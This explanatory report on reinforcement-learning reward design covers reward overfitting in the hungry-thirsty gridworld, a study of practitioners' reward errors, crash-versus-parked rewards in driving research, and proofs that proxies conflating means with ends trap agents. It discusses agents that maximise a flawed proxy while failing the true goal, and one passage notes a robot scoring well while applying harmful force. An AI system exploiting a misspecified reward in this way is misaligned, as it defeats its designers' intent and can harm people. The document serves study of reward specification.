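Suppose the first step of the walk has weight 1. The first meal comes D steps later and has weight γ^D, and the agent gets it with probability 0.9^D. Each further meal is one step later and needs one more step without thirst. The discounted number of meals in a trip is therefore

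(0.9γ)^D + (0.9γ)^(D+1) + (0.9γ)^(D+2) + … = (0.9γ)^D/(1 − 0.9γ).

With γ = 0.5 and D = 9, this comes to 0.0014. Each meal earns 0.95 more than a step at the water, so the trip gains about 0.0013.

But the agent loses 0.05 for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty, and it can become thirsty on the first step of the trip. On average, a trip includes about 0.30 thirsty steps, after discounting each one by when it happens. The agent therefore loses about 0.015 per trip, more than ten times what it gains.

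The same sums for the three values of γ that Booth and colleagues used in their experiments are:

| Discount factor, γ | Gain from meals | Loss from being thirsty | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.08 | 0.29 | Travel |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.05 | Travel |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.015 | Stay |

The agent stops eating when γ drops from 0.68 to 0.67. Lowering γ shrinks both columns, but the gain from meals shrinks much faster because meals are at least nine steps away, while thirst may be close.

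This reversal could not happen with [0, 0, 1, 1], because the water gives no reward. Discounting does harm here only because the designer has added a second source of reward that is closer to the agent than the food.

Muslimani and colleagues treat the reward function and the discount factor as a pair because, in their definition, the two together determine how behaviours rank by expected discounted return. A designer who lowers γ to make training more stable may therefore change which behaviour is best without changing the reward vector. With the expert's vector [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] and a distance of 3, the calculation put travelling narrowly ahead, but lowering γ to 0.95 is enough to put staying very slightly ahead.

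### Where the error lies

In each of these cases, an agent that stays at the water gets the highest return available under the vector and discount factor that the designer chose, so a better learning algorithm would arrive at the same policy. The error is in the reward as written, which makes staying to drink worth more than walking and eating. The designer never intended this. More generally, rewarding a step toward a goal can keep the agent from reaching the goal if it can collect that reward without going further.

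An agent may also fail to eat when its reward function is sound, because learning algorithms often don't find the optimal policy. The vector [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] has a penalty ratio of 0.31, so by the calculation an agent following the optimal policy will travel up to 12 steps, farther than any trip on the small grid. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with this vector on that grid with γ = 0.99, using three learning algorithms and a range of settings. After 10,000 training episodes, the agents ate an average of 1.6 times per run. Agents trained the same way with [0, 0, 10, 10], the true metric multiplied by ten, averaged about 50 meals.

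Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a failure of this second kind in a different gridworld. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It gets a reward for reaching the goal and another for relieving three artificial needs that build up over time: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents trained with a standard algorithm solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

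This resembles the behavior of the agent at the water, which also found an easy source of reward and gave up on the task, but here the reward for relief is capped. It equals the drop in the agent's total need, so over an episode it can't add up to more than the agent's starting need of 0.75. In the hungry-thirsty gridworld, if b is positive, drinking earns the agent b on every step for as long as the run lasts.

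Metoyer used a method close to the one used here to check whether giving up could be the better choice, comparing the most an agent could earn without solving the task with what it would earn by solving it. In each of the 200 layouts compared, at least one route to the goal earned more than 0.75 in total.

The layout mattered here too. When needs grew at the fastest rate tested, the shortest route to the goal earned no more than 0.75 in 35 of the 200 layouts. In those layouts, solving the task was the better option only if the agent also dropped the key and picked it up again on the way, to relieve a need. An agent that optimised this reward perfectly would press the reset button once or twice and then go to the goal. The trained agents instead ended up acting almost at random.

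The number of meals alone isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of failure. An agent that never eats may have learned the best policy for a bad reward, or it may have failed to learn a good policy from a good reward, and the remedies are different. More exploration or a better algorithm could get an agent trained on [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0] to eat. With [−1, 0, 1, 1] and food 9 steps away, only a change to the reward would work.

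## How the learning algorithm changes which reward works

Agents can go hungry even when the reward function is valid, as happened with agents trained on [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0]. Whether they do depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward.

The reward vector [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is the true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 10.5 and lowered by 0.5, so the two have the same optimal policy at every distance and every discount factor. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 vectors, including these two, using four algorithms. The true metric was the best of the 107 for one algorithm, A2C. But when trained on the rescaled version, A2C agents ate only about 12 times per run over 5,000 runs, while Q-learning agents ate about 60 times per run.

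### What it means to overfit a reward function

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) looked for general features that make a reward function quick to learn from. They found, mainly in tests with Q-learning, that penalising every step led to faster learning than rewarding arrival at the goal. Booth and colleagues suggest that learning speed may depend on the combination of reward function, algorithm and settings, not on the reward function alone. If so, a designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well may be fitting it to that algorithm.

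Their definition of reward overfitting starts from the learning context, which is the combination of a learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. Let D be the whole range of contexts that matter to the designer, and D₁ the one or few in which the designer tests the reward. Write E[M | r, D] for the average true metric of agents trained with reward function r in contexts drawn from D. The reward function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another one, r₂, for which both of these hold:

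E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

The first inequality means that r₁ brings in more meals than r₂ in the contexts used for tuning, and the second means that r₂ brings in more across the whole range. A designer who tests only in D₁ will pick r₁ and see no sign that r₂ is the better choice. The definition adapts an idea from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data closely but do badly on new data. Here the reward function replaces the model, and learning contexts replace the data.

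Both reward functions can be valid. The definition sets no minimum size for either gap, so even a tiny difference counts. Whether a reward function counts as overfit also depends on what D includes. Someone who will only ever use one algorithm on one map loses nothing by overfitting to that combination.

### Changing the settings of Q-learning

The larger experiment used 5,196 vectors, with entries drawn from nine values between −1 and 1. (The filter the paper describes would leave only 3,996 of the 6,561 possible vectors, so the one used was probably looser.) For each vector, Booth and colleagues trained 10 Q-learning agents for 2,000 runs each. They repeated this with discount factors of γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and learning rates of α = 0.05 and 0.25. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, so a slow learner scored badly even if it ended up with a good policy.

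Some reward vectors did well in one setting and badly in another. The vector [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] was among the most extreme cases, so 1,000 more agents were trained on it in each of two settings. The agents averaged about 94,000 meals (47 per run) with γ = 0.8 and about 12,600 (6 per run) with γ = 0.99.

With this reward vector, the optimal policy is to go and eat, regardless of γ. The vector gives −1 on every step except those on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, so waiting at the water earns nothing extra. A lower γ can sometimes change which policy is optimal, but that can't be the explanation here.

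The likely cause is the same optimism about untried actions that helped agents explore in the 2009 search, although the paper does not test this. Under this vector, even an agent that eats as often as possible has a negative return, so neglected actions look better than eating until their entries have fallen to realistic values. With α = 0.05, an entry needs roughly 2,000 updates to fall two-thirds of the way at γ = 0.99, but only about 100 at γ = 0.8. Even on the small grid, where the agent uses about 200 entries, the 400,000 training steps allow at most about 2,000 updates per entry. The penalty for hunger was small in the 2009 search, but here the optimism seems to last for most of the training.

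The best vector also changed with the settings. To check that this wasn't due to chance, Booth and colleagues compared each setting's best vector with the top three from another setting, training 1,000 agents with each vector. The setting's own best vector performed significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Both exceptions involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at γ = 0.99, which is again the true metric rescaled and shifted. In the larger test, it did at least as well as the original winner at γ = 0.5 and clearly better than the original winner at γ = 0.8, with about 107,000 meals against 88,000. So this vector was a good choice at all three discount factors, which was not apparent from the original contest, with only 10 agents per vector. But it lost when the learning rate rose to 0.25, with about 54,000 meals against 77,000.

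This winning vector has no thirst penalty, whereas the best vector in the 2009 search had a small one. The agents here had more than five times as many steps to learn in, so they may have had less need for a penalty to steer them toward drinking. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

### Changing the algorithm

Three of the four algorithms in the second experiment use neural networks. DDQN (double deep Q-network) replaces the Q-learning table with a network. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) each train one network that outputs the probability of every action and another that estimates returns. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

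Training one of these agents took 3 to 11 minutes, too long to test 5,196 vectors, so Booth and colleagues used 107 vectors that expert practitioners had written and that were valid at least in the easy layouts. They trained 10 agents per vector with each algorithm, for 5,000 runs on the 6×6 grid.

The two algorithms differed most on the vector [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. DDQN agents trained on it averaged 232,055 meals in total, about 46 per run, while A2C agents averaged 107, or roughly one every 47 runs. By the earlier calculation, without discounting, an agent that optimised this reward would walk up to 11 steps for food, so in most layouts A2C had failed to learn.

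These figures overstate the gap, however, because the largest of hundreds of noisy differences is usually inflated by luck. When the researchers trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, DDQN fell to about 139,000 meals and A2C rose to about 15,000. The difference was still ninefold and statistically significant.

The best reward vector differed between the two algorithms in five of the six pairs. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. This result counts against the usual argument for rewarding drinking, that agents learn too slowly from meals alone. According to the paper, all the algorithms offered to its expert participants could learn from this sparse reward. The result also shows that the advice to penalise every step doesn't always hold, since [0, 0, 1, 1] has no penalties.

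A rescaled copy of the same reward can work very differently when the algorithm uses a neural network, because the size of the rewards acts like one of the algorithm's settings. In a Q-learning table, multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies all the entries by ten, which leaves their order, and so the agent's choices, almost unchanged. In a neural network, larger rewards produce larger errors and therefore larger updates, much as a higher learning rate would. A2C and PPO usually also include a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and that bonus counts for less when rewards are large.

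### How far the rankings agree

Extreme cases show that overfitting can happen. To find out how common it is, Booth and colleagues ranked all the vectors by score in each learning context and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This statistic looks at every pair of vectors and asks whether two contexts agree on which one is better:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

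They used τ-b, a version that also corrects for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means the contexts agree on half the pairs, as two random orderings would. The last column below converts τ into the share of pairs on which two contexts agree, ignoring ties.

| Learning contexts compared | Vectors | τ | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
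| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

At face value, these numbers mean that knowing which of two reward vectors does better at one learning rate tells a designer almost nothing about which will do better at another.

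The comparisons between discount factors are somewhat weaker evidence, because for some vectors a lower γ changes the optimal policy as well as the learning. The comparison between learning rates doesn't have this problem, and its result is just as low.

Noise is a more serious worry. Each score averages only 10 agents, and if many vectors are about equally good, chance will decide their order and push τ towards zero. Booth and colleagues do not report ranking the vectors twice in the same context with fresh agents and comparing the rankings, which would test for this. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* gives an example of how unreliable such rankings can be. Its searches scored each reward on three training runs per task. The top three rewards from one search method all ranked above the top three from another, but the order reversed on fresh runs.

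The sample for the algorithm comparisons is also small, at 107 vectors. If two algorithms' scores were unrelated, chance alone would often produce values of τ between about -0.13 and 0.13, and only the result for PPO and A2C is clearly outside that range. The other results rule out close agreement between the measured scores, but they can't distinguish a weak relationship from none. Each deep algorithm also ran with only one group of settings, so a poor result for A2C may reflect those settings more than A2C itself.

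The retests with 1,000 agents show that a valid reward can work in one context and fail in another. How often this happens is much less certain, and all these results come from a single gridworld.

### Evidence from other environments

No later study appears to have repeated these experiments in full or disputed them, but work on other tasks suggests the same conclusion. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained PPO agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They varied one algorithm setting and one reward weight at a time, with 100 values of each, and trained 10 agents for every combination. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the settings, the best weight on velocity depended on them less, and the best weight on tilting hardly depended on them.

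They then tuned rewards and settings on four tasks, separately and together. For a simulated humanoid trained with PPO to walk as far as possible, the median score was 4,464 when they tuned only the reward, 4,826 when they tuned only the settings, and 5,433 when they tuned both. On easier tasks, tuning both usually did no better than tuning one. So the dependence also exists outside the gridworld, but its size varies by task and even between parts of the same reward function.

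Which reward works better also depends on the environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* compared two rewards found by search. Its planned tests did not show the first to be better than the second on either of the two tasks used to select them. On a third task that neither search had seen, the first was clearly better, with an average success rate during training of 0.46 against 0.30.

Improvements also failed to carry over in methods that use language models to write rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for such methods across nine tasks and found that only four clearly helped. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the procedure for writing rewards.

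### Comparing algorithms fairly

Reward overfitting makes it hard to tell whether one algorithm is better than another. Suppose a researcher adds a component to an algorithm, adjusts the reward until the new version works well, and then removes the component to measure its effect. If performance drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may just have been fitted to the version that included it. In the gridworld, a researcher who compared DDQN and A2C using only [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] would conclude that A2C hardly works.

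Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define two reward functions. The first states the problem and stays fixed. The second is a setting of the learner, like the learning rate, which practitioners may change freely to help training. The discount factor is already used in both ways.

In the gridworld, the reward vector for the stated goal is [0, 0, 1, 1], while the training reward could be any vector. A fair comparison would train each algorithm on the vector that suits it, tune each by the same amount, and compare the number of meals eaten. An algorithm would then get no credit for earning a lot of its training reward.

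Knox, one of the paper's authors, gives a practical version of this advice in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Knox recommends first writing a reward function that matches the goal, then optionally adding a separate one to guide learning, and plotting both returns during training. If the return that includes the guidance rises while the other stays flat, the agent is getting better at the wrong thing. The two reward functions can also have different discount factors. Knox examined eight papers on autonomous driving that added such guidance to their rewards, and none explicitly described the separation.

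A training reward that doesn't have to state the goal can look very strange. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the learner's current policy as an input to the design and keeps the original reward separate. In a worst-case example from one of its proofs, the first training reward gives the maximum to every action except the worst, which the learner then drops. The next reward also penalises the second-worst action, and so on. The first reward would be an absurd description of the goal, since it rates almost every bad action as highly as the best one.

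A training reward can also change while the agent learns. In *LiveTune*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Sheybani and colleagues (2024) let people adjust the four entries of the reward vector during training in the hungry-thirsty gridworld. They report a fivefold improvement over their baseline, but did not test whether the resulting rewards suited other algorithms.

Keeping the definitions apart does not make a training reward safe, because an agent trained on a bad one will still stay at the water. It also leaves open how to judge a training reward. Muslimani and colleagues list overfitting among the drawbacks of judging a reward by training an agent on it. When they had to do this, they averaged over three algorithms, six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten random seeds, so they trained 540 agents for every reward function. All three algorithms were closely related and learn a table of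 values, so even this average is weak evidence of how a reward would work with PPO or A2C.

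## How expert practitioners wrote the reward, and where they went wrong

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent or two, look at the result and adjust. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people do this in the hungry-thirsty gridworld. All had studied reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher, from four US universities.

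Each session lasted an hour. Participants read the goal and the rules of the task, then chose the four entries of the reward vector, a learning algorithm and its settings. They trained at least three agents, thinking aloud as they worked. While an agent trained, the software plotted the number of meals in each run, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Afterwards participants could watch the agent move around the grid. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination. Everyone received $40, and participants whose agents were among the ten that ate the most received another $10.

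### Most of the rewards failed on long trips

Booth and colleagues then ran the validity test on each submitted reward. Value iteration, the algorithm behind the test, gives every state s a value V(s) and repeatedly replaces it with the best expected result of any action:

V(s) ← max over a of E[r + γV(s′)]

The procedure stops when no value changes by more than 0.01, and the policy then takes the best action in each state. No agent has to learn anything, so a failure points to the reward vector or to the participant's choice of γ.

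| Grid | Valid in adjacent corners | Valid in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4×4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best possible agent falls short when food and water are in opposite corners. With so few people, a true rate of valid rewards anywhere from about 30% to 64% would fit the result. The table includes two grids because the first 12 participants struggled on the larger one, and the researchers switched to the smaller one for everyone else. More people passed on the small grid, as expected with shorter trips, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

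The test is strict, since an agent that eats slightly too little fails just like one that never eats. Participants also had no direct reason to pass it, because the bonus depended on how much one trained agent ate. A reward that let agents learn quickly in most layouts could be a sensible entry even if it failed in the hardest ones.

The participants didn't need to take that risk, which weakens the excuse. Every algorithm on offer could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], which can't fail the validity test. Yet 97% of participants shaped the reward, adding reward for intermediate steps to help the agent learn.

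### Good rewards that participants threw away

Participants tried an average of 4.1 different vectors each, and many discarded one that worked better, with at least one algorithm, than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every vector a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one of these algorithms, any discarded vector beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 meals over 5,000 runs, or four meals per run. By this measure, 15 of the 22 people they could assess (68%) had overfitted. They could not assess the other eight, who had tried only one vector or had submitted one that was invalid even in the easy layouts.

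One participant, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN agents about 28 meals per run, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave them 0.2. The two vectors describe almost the same task, since their penalty ratios are 0.25 and 0.26 and, by the earlier calculation, an optimal agent would walk up to 14 steps for food under either. The main difference is that the second vector's rewards are about 100 times larger, which strongly affects a neural network. Another participant had said that "the reward scaling factor must be very large" because the agent might rarely see food.

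The 68% probably overstates the problem. By the paper's definition, an overfit reward must also do better in the context where the designer tuned it. This test didn't check that, because it ignored the algorithms and settings that participants had used. With about three discarded vectors per person and three algorithms, a discarded reward also had several chances to come out ahead by luck. In a stricter version reported in an appendix, which averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had discarded a clearly better reward.

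### Ranking the states

Booth and colleagues also analysed what participants said as they worked. Most (83%) ranked how good or bad it was to be in each of the four states, then turned that ranking into numbers. The paper identifies this habit, and the lack of attention to how rewards add up, as the main cause of invalid rewards.

P25, whose vector opened this report, explained each number. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets the maximum, 1.0. Being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, so being only hungry gets 0.3 and being only thirsty gets −0.35. Being both hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1.0.

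The agent collects the 0.3 again on every step it spends at the water, so the number doesn't work as a grade of how well placed the agent is. The ranking behind it makes sense, because an agent that is only hungry can go and eat, while a thirsty one has to find water first.

A ranking fixes only the order of the four numbers, and P25's error was in their relative sizes. The vector [−0.15, −0.05, −0.1, 1.0] ranks the states exactly as P25 did. By the earlier calculation, an optimal agent would walk up to 21 steps for food under it, which is farther than any trip in either grid. P25 could not have chosen between this vector and the original by thinking about one state at a time, because the difference appears only in the total reward for a whole trip.

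About 30% of participants did mention accumulation or how often the agent would visit each state. P23 put it most clearly, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, made worse by a negative reward for being both, because the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has both flaws and fails when food and water are in opposite corners. P23 may have noticed the problem too late, or the vector may have worked in the layouts P23 saw.

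The evidence that ranking states causes the errors is only suggestive. The percentages imply that at least nine people ranked the states and still submitted a vector that was valid in opposite corners. No comparison group designed rewards in another way, and the task may have encouraged ranking, since the software asked for one number for each of four states. In the lecture on aligned reinforcement learning problems, Knox suggests another possible cause, which is that the word "reward" misleads designers. In everyday use a reward is a response to something good, which is how most participants used it.

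### The same habit in people who train agents by hand

Earlier experiments had found something similar in people who train an agent by signalling approval or disapproval as it acts, rather than by writing a formula. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers tend to give more positive feedback than negative. If the agent values future reward highly, and reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can earn more reward by repeating a loop that wins approval than by finishing the task. Knox and Stone call this failure "positive circuits".

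Earlier projects had mostly avoided the problem by making the agent short-sighted. Designers who program a reward rarely use a discount factor (γ) below 0.9, but researchers working with human feedback had used values such as 0.75, 0.7 and 0. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action, so it is enough for the trainer to judge one action at a time.

This remedy would not have helped P25. A trainer can approve of a step towards the food, but the four entries of the reward vector don't depend on where the agent is. With γ = 0, all moves across the middle of the grid have the same value, so the agent has no reason to head for the food or the water.

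Knox and Stone had more success when they instead let the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that reaching it no longer cut off further reward. The gridworld already works this way, because a meal doesn't end the run. P25's agent still stays at the water, so judging one moment at a time also causes trouble in tasks that don't end at a goal.

### Trial and error in professional work

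Professionals seem to design rewards by the same basic method as students, which is trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two universities and the AI research divisions of two large companies, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error in designing their most recent reward. When writing the first version, fifteen had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, and only ten had started by specifying a performance objective. Shi and Knox still describe trial and error as common among experts in 2026.

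The most detailed evidence from professional work concerns self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers from respected conferences and journals and studied ten of them closely, often by writing to the researchers. Eight teams described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. (The gridworld paper cites this as a finding about every paper in the review, which goes further than the evidence.)

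Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, with rewards or penalties for things like keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, changing lanes and steering straight. These are hints about how to drive well, but they are sometimes bad advice. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards were described in enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crashed car the higher return. Knox illustrates how this can happen with a reward of +1 for each stage of progress and −1 for a crash. Four stages and a crash add up to +3, while staying parked earns 0. Each number has the right sign, but the total is wrong, much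 as it was for P25.

A more demanding test asks how often a car may crash before the reward function favours leaving it parked. Let p be the chance of a successful trip. The break-even point is where

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

One of the nine rewards gives 1 for getting through an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step. If we ignore the small time penalty and count staying parked as 0, driving breaks even when p, the probability of a successful crossing, is 10/11. A car that crashed slightly less than once for every ten successful crossings would get more reward by driving than by staying parked.

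Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per crash and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap that large.

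Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a heavy penalty it may learn not to move, and then it never improves. This is the same trap as staying at the water in the gridworld, and the driving papers mostly avoided it by setting the penalty too low. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the true penalty first, then starting training with a lower one and raising it to the true level as the agent improves.

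The review covered only finished reward functions, so it can't show whether the researchers had ranked states as P25 did. It found that published work contained serious errors in the totals, even though the researchers had far longer than an hour.

### Would more time have caught the errors?

A practitioner might reply that nobody deploys an agent after 55 minutes. In real work, the designer would see the agent standing at the water, realise what was wrong and change the reward.

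In the survey, 18 of the 24 practitioners said they judged rewards by watching the trained agent, and seven had caught their latest agent exploiting a loophole in the reward and closed the loophole. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and they think trial and error is probably the reason. An agent that never eats is a blatant failure, so P25 might well have found it with another hour.

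The participants had better feedback than most designers get, because they knew the true metric and could see it plotted for every run. But they couldn't see how their reward would work in layouts they hadn't tried. Only a third of the random layouts use opposite corners, so someone who tested a reward on three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing it in such a layout. More time would help only if the designer used it to test the same reward on new layouts instead of adjusting it.

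Watching the agent also doesn't reveal whether the reward or the learning is at fault. When performance levelled off too low, 13 of the practitioners surveyed changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. A flawed reward can go unnoticed too, because a half-trained agent may eat reasonably often even when the optimal policy is to stay at the water. The flaw then appears only with further training, which Knox and colleagues suspect designers usually do once they have settled on a reward.

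A later study suggests that repeatedly adjusting a reward isn't enough to get it right. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. The five who worked without the aid being tested adjusted the weights 50 times on average, yet agents trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in only 20% of attempts. The reported spread implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. These participants couldn't train agents while they were adjusting the weights, so the study doesn't test what they would have learned from watching the agents.

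Failures are also unusually easy to spot in the gridworld, because anyone can count meals. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots caring for patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, so a designer who relied on watching could easily have kept that reward.

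## Why rewarding a means can defeat the end

In the hungry-thirsty gridworld, eating is a terminal goal, which the designer wants for its own sake, while drinking is an instrumental goal, which matters only because it makes eating possible. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied what happens when a reward function treats instrumental goals as terminal.

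The paper's opening example is Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. She makes the same choice either way, so the assistant can't tell from the choice alone what she wants.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments, even slightly confusing a means with an end leads to the worst possible behaviour. An agent rewarded for whatever a person finds useful may therefore not reach the goal the way that person would.

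### Blending value into reward

The agent in their paper runs forever without discounting, so it maximises its average reward per step. Let r(s) be the true reward in state s, and r* the highest average that any policy can achieve. The relative value of a state is then

V(s) is the expected sum of (r − r*) over all future steps for an agent that starts in s and follows the best policy.

Relative value measures the head start that a state gives the agent. (The exact definition discounts later steps and takes the limit as γ approaches 1.) A state can have a low reward but a high value. For example, an agent that has just drunk at the water is in such a state, because drinking isn't a meal but makes meals possible.

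A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a blend of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

This only has to hold up to scale and shift, which don't affect which policy is best. The weight β is the degree to which the proxy conflates reward with value. The proxy is close to the true reward when β is near 0 and is pure value when β = 1.

### Three states and a trap

The environment in the proof has only three states. M is a large number and ε is a small probability.

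| State | True reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental goal, which works with probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Nothing; it returns to the common state on the next step |

The best policy is to move whenever possible. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. It collects a reward of 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. In general, the average reward per step is r* = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

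Suppose the proxy keeps the true rewards for the common state and the terminal goal, but gives x instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns x per step, while one that keeps moving averages (20 + x)/102. Staying earns more if x is greater than 20/101, or about 0.198.

At x = 0.19 the agent behaves perfectly. At x = 0.20 it stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets a true average of −1, the lowest possible. The terminal goal still earns 100 times as much as the instrumental goal, but the agent can be at the instrumental goal on every step and at the terminal goal on fewer than one step in a hundred.

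Conflating an instrumental goal with the terminal goal produces this kind of proxy because the instrumental goal is one step away from the terminal goal and has almost the same value. The table sets the value of the common state to 0.

| State | True reward | Relative value | Proxy with β = 0.05 | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
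| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 | 19.98 |

The agent moves on when β = 0.05 and stays when β = 0.1, switching at about β = 0.061. When M is large and ε is small, the switching point is close to 1/M + ε, so less conflation is enough to make the agent stay when the terminal goal is more valuable and harder to reach.

Theorem 1 turns this into a general result about the three-state environment. Take any degree of conflation β* above 0, however small. Then for every large enough M and small enough ε, and for every proxy r̂ that conflates reward and value to at least the degree β*,

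if a policy π̂ maximises the average of r̂, its true average reward is −1.

The proof shows that ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*² are enough. These bounds are much stricter than necessary. For β* = 0.1 they require M to be above 900, although M = 20 already traps the agent when ε = 0.01.

The theorem shows that, for a given degree of conflation, there are environments where that degree is ruinous. In any one environment, though, a small enough degree may do no harm, as with β = 0.05 in the table. Marklund and colleagues leave extending the theorem beyond three states to future work.

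### Why a weaker agent can do better

In the three-state example, an agent that chose between staying and moving by coin toss would average a true score of about 0.09. That is nearly half the best possible score and far above the −1 that an agent gets by optimising the flawed proxy perfectly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this pattern for errors in general, not just conflation. It gives conditions under which a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy for good outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. Preventing this through the reward alone would require an impractical amount of information from the designer. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so the proxy has to be right about an enormous number of them.

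They also prove that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only mildly. Practical ways to do this include stopping optimisation early and keeping the agent's policy close to a safe starting policy.

The main theorem assumes that the agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is. This is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one power cut will presumably dislike the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The coin-tossing example needs no such assumption, but it shows only that the pattern can occur.

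### How well food and water fit

Marklund and colleagues expect conflation to be dangerous in environments with two properties:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Food has the first property on long routes but barely on the shortest, so a larger reward for not being thirsty is safe there. The water has the second property because every meal depends on a drink, and the agent can stay at the water indefinitely but gets no meals there.

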